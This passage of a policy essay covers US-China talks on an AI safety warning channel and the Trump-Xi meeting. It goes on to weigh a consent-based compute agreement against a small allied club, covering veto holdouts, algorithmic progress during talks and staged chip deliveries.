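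By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and senior officials were still contacting one another directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, published before the White House released its account of the meeting, reported that China's account did not mention AI chips. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Trump told the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, thought safety talks had probably become less likely since the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, because Beijing no longer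 knew whom to talk to in Washington.

A warning channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, and it would work without anyone counting either country's chips. Shared tests might do more for compute governance over time, because governments that measure danger differently will struggle to agree on what to limit. But verifying such a limit would require China to let inspectors into its data centres, and neither government has publicly offered such access.

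Trump also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. He could have offered the sales in exchange for inspections, but the only condition in CNA's account is the chips' age.

### What is the case against seeking consent?

Some people would rather keep cutting-edge AI within a small club of American allies than bargain with everyone. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls this a "strategy of control". A small club can act quickly and has less need to offer outsiders concessions for their support.

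Algorithms keep improving during negotiations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, two years of talks would use up nearly half of the 4.2 years for which a fixed limit can hold back a country that starts at one hundredth of that limit. The country could also buy more chips in the meantime. Suppliers can reduce the harm from this delay by keeping temporary controls in place during the talks, though other governments may then doubt that they are negotiating freely.

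Holdouts become a problem if every member has a veto. Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is about 60% with ten governments and 29% with 24. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another. Majority voting removes the veto, but an outvoted country may obey only because it values membership, which is close to acquiescence. Its government might still accept the result as legitimate if it had agreed to the voting procedure and expected to win other votes.

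Suppliers can also win over holdouts by weakening the rule. If a government refuses to admit inspectors to its military sites, for example, the others may exempt such sites to get its signature. They would then have wider agreement but a worse chance of finding a secret program. The current declarations avoid this problem mostly because they require very little. Many governments have signed them, but that doesn't show they would accept inspections.

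The most serious objection is that a country could take the benefits and then leave. O'Keefe warns that it might keep the shared chips and model weights, undermining the agreement. Suppliers could reduce this risk by delivering in stages. If they promised 50,000 chips in five equal annual deliveries, a country that left after two would have only 20,000. Remote access is safer still, because the supplier keeps the chips and can end the service.

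But a benefit that the supplier can easily withdraw leaves the recipient as dependent as before and gives it less reason to abandon its own chip program. Putting the chips in a shared centre in another country might stop a recipient from carrying them off, and requiring several governments to agree before anyone lost access might stop the supplier from cutting off a member alone. The host country could still seize the centre, so the members would have to choose a host they all trusted.
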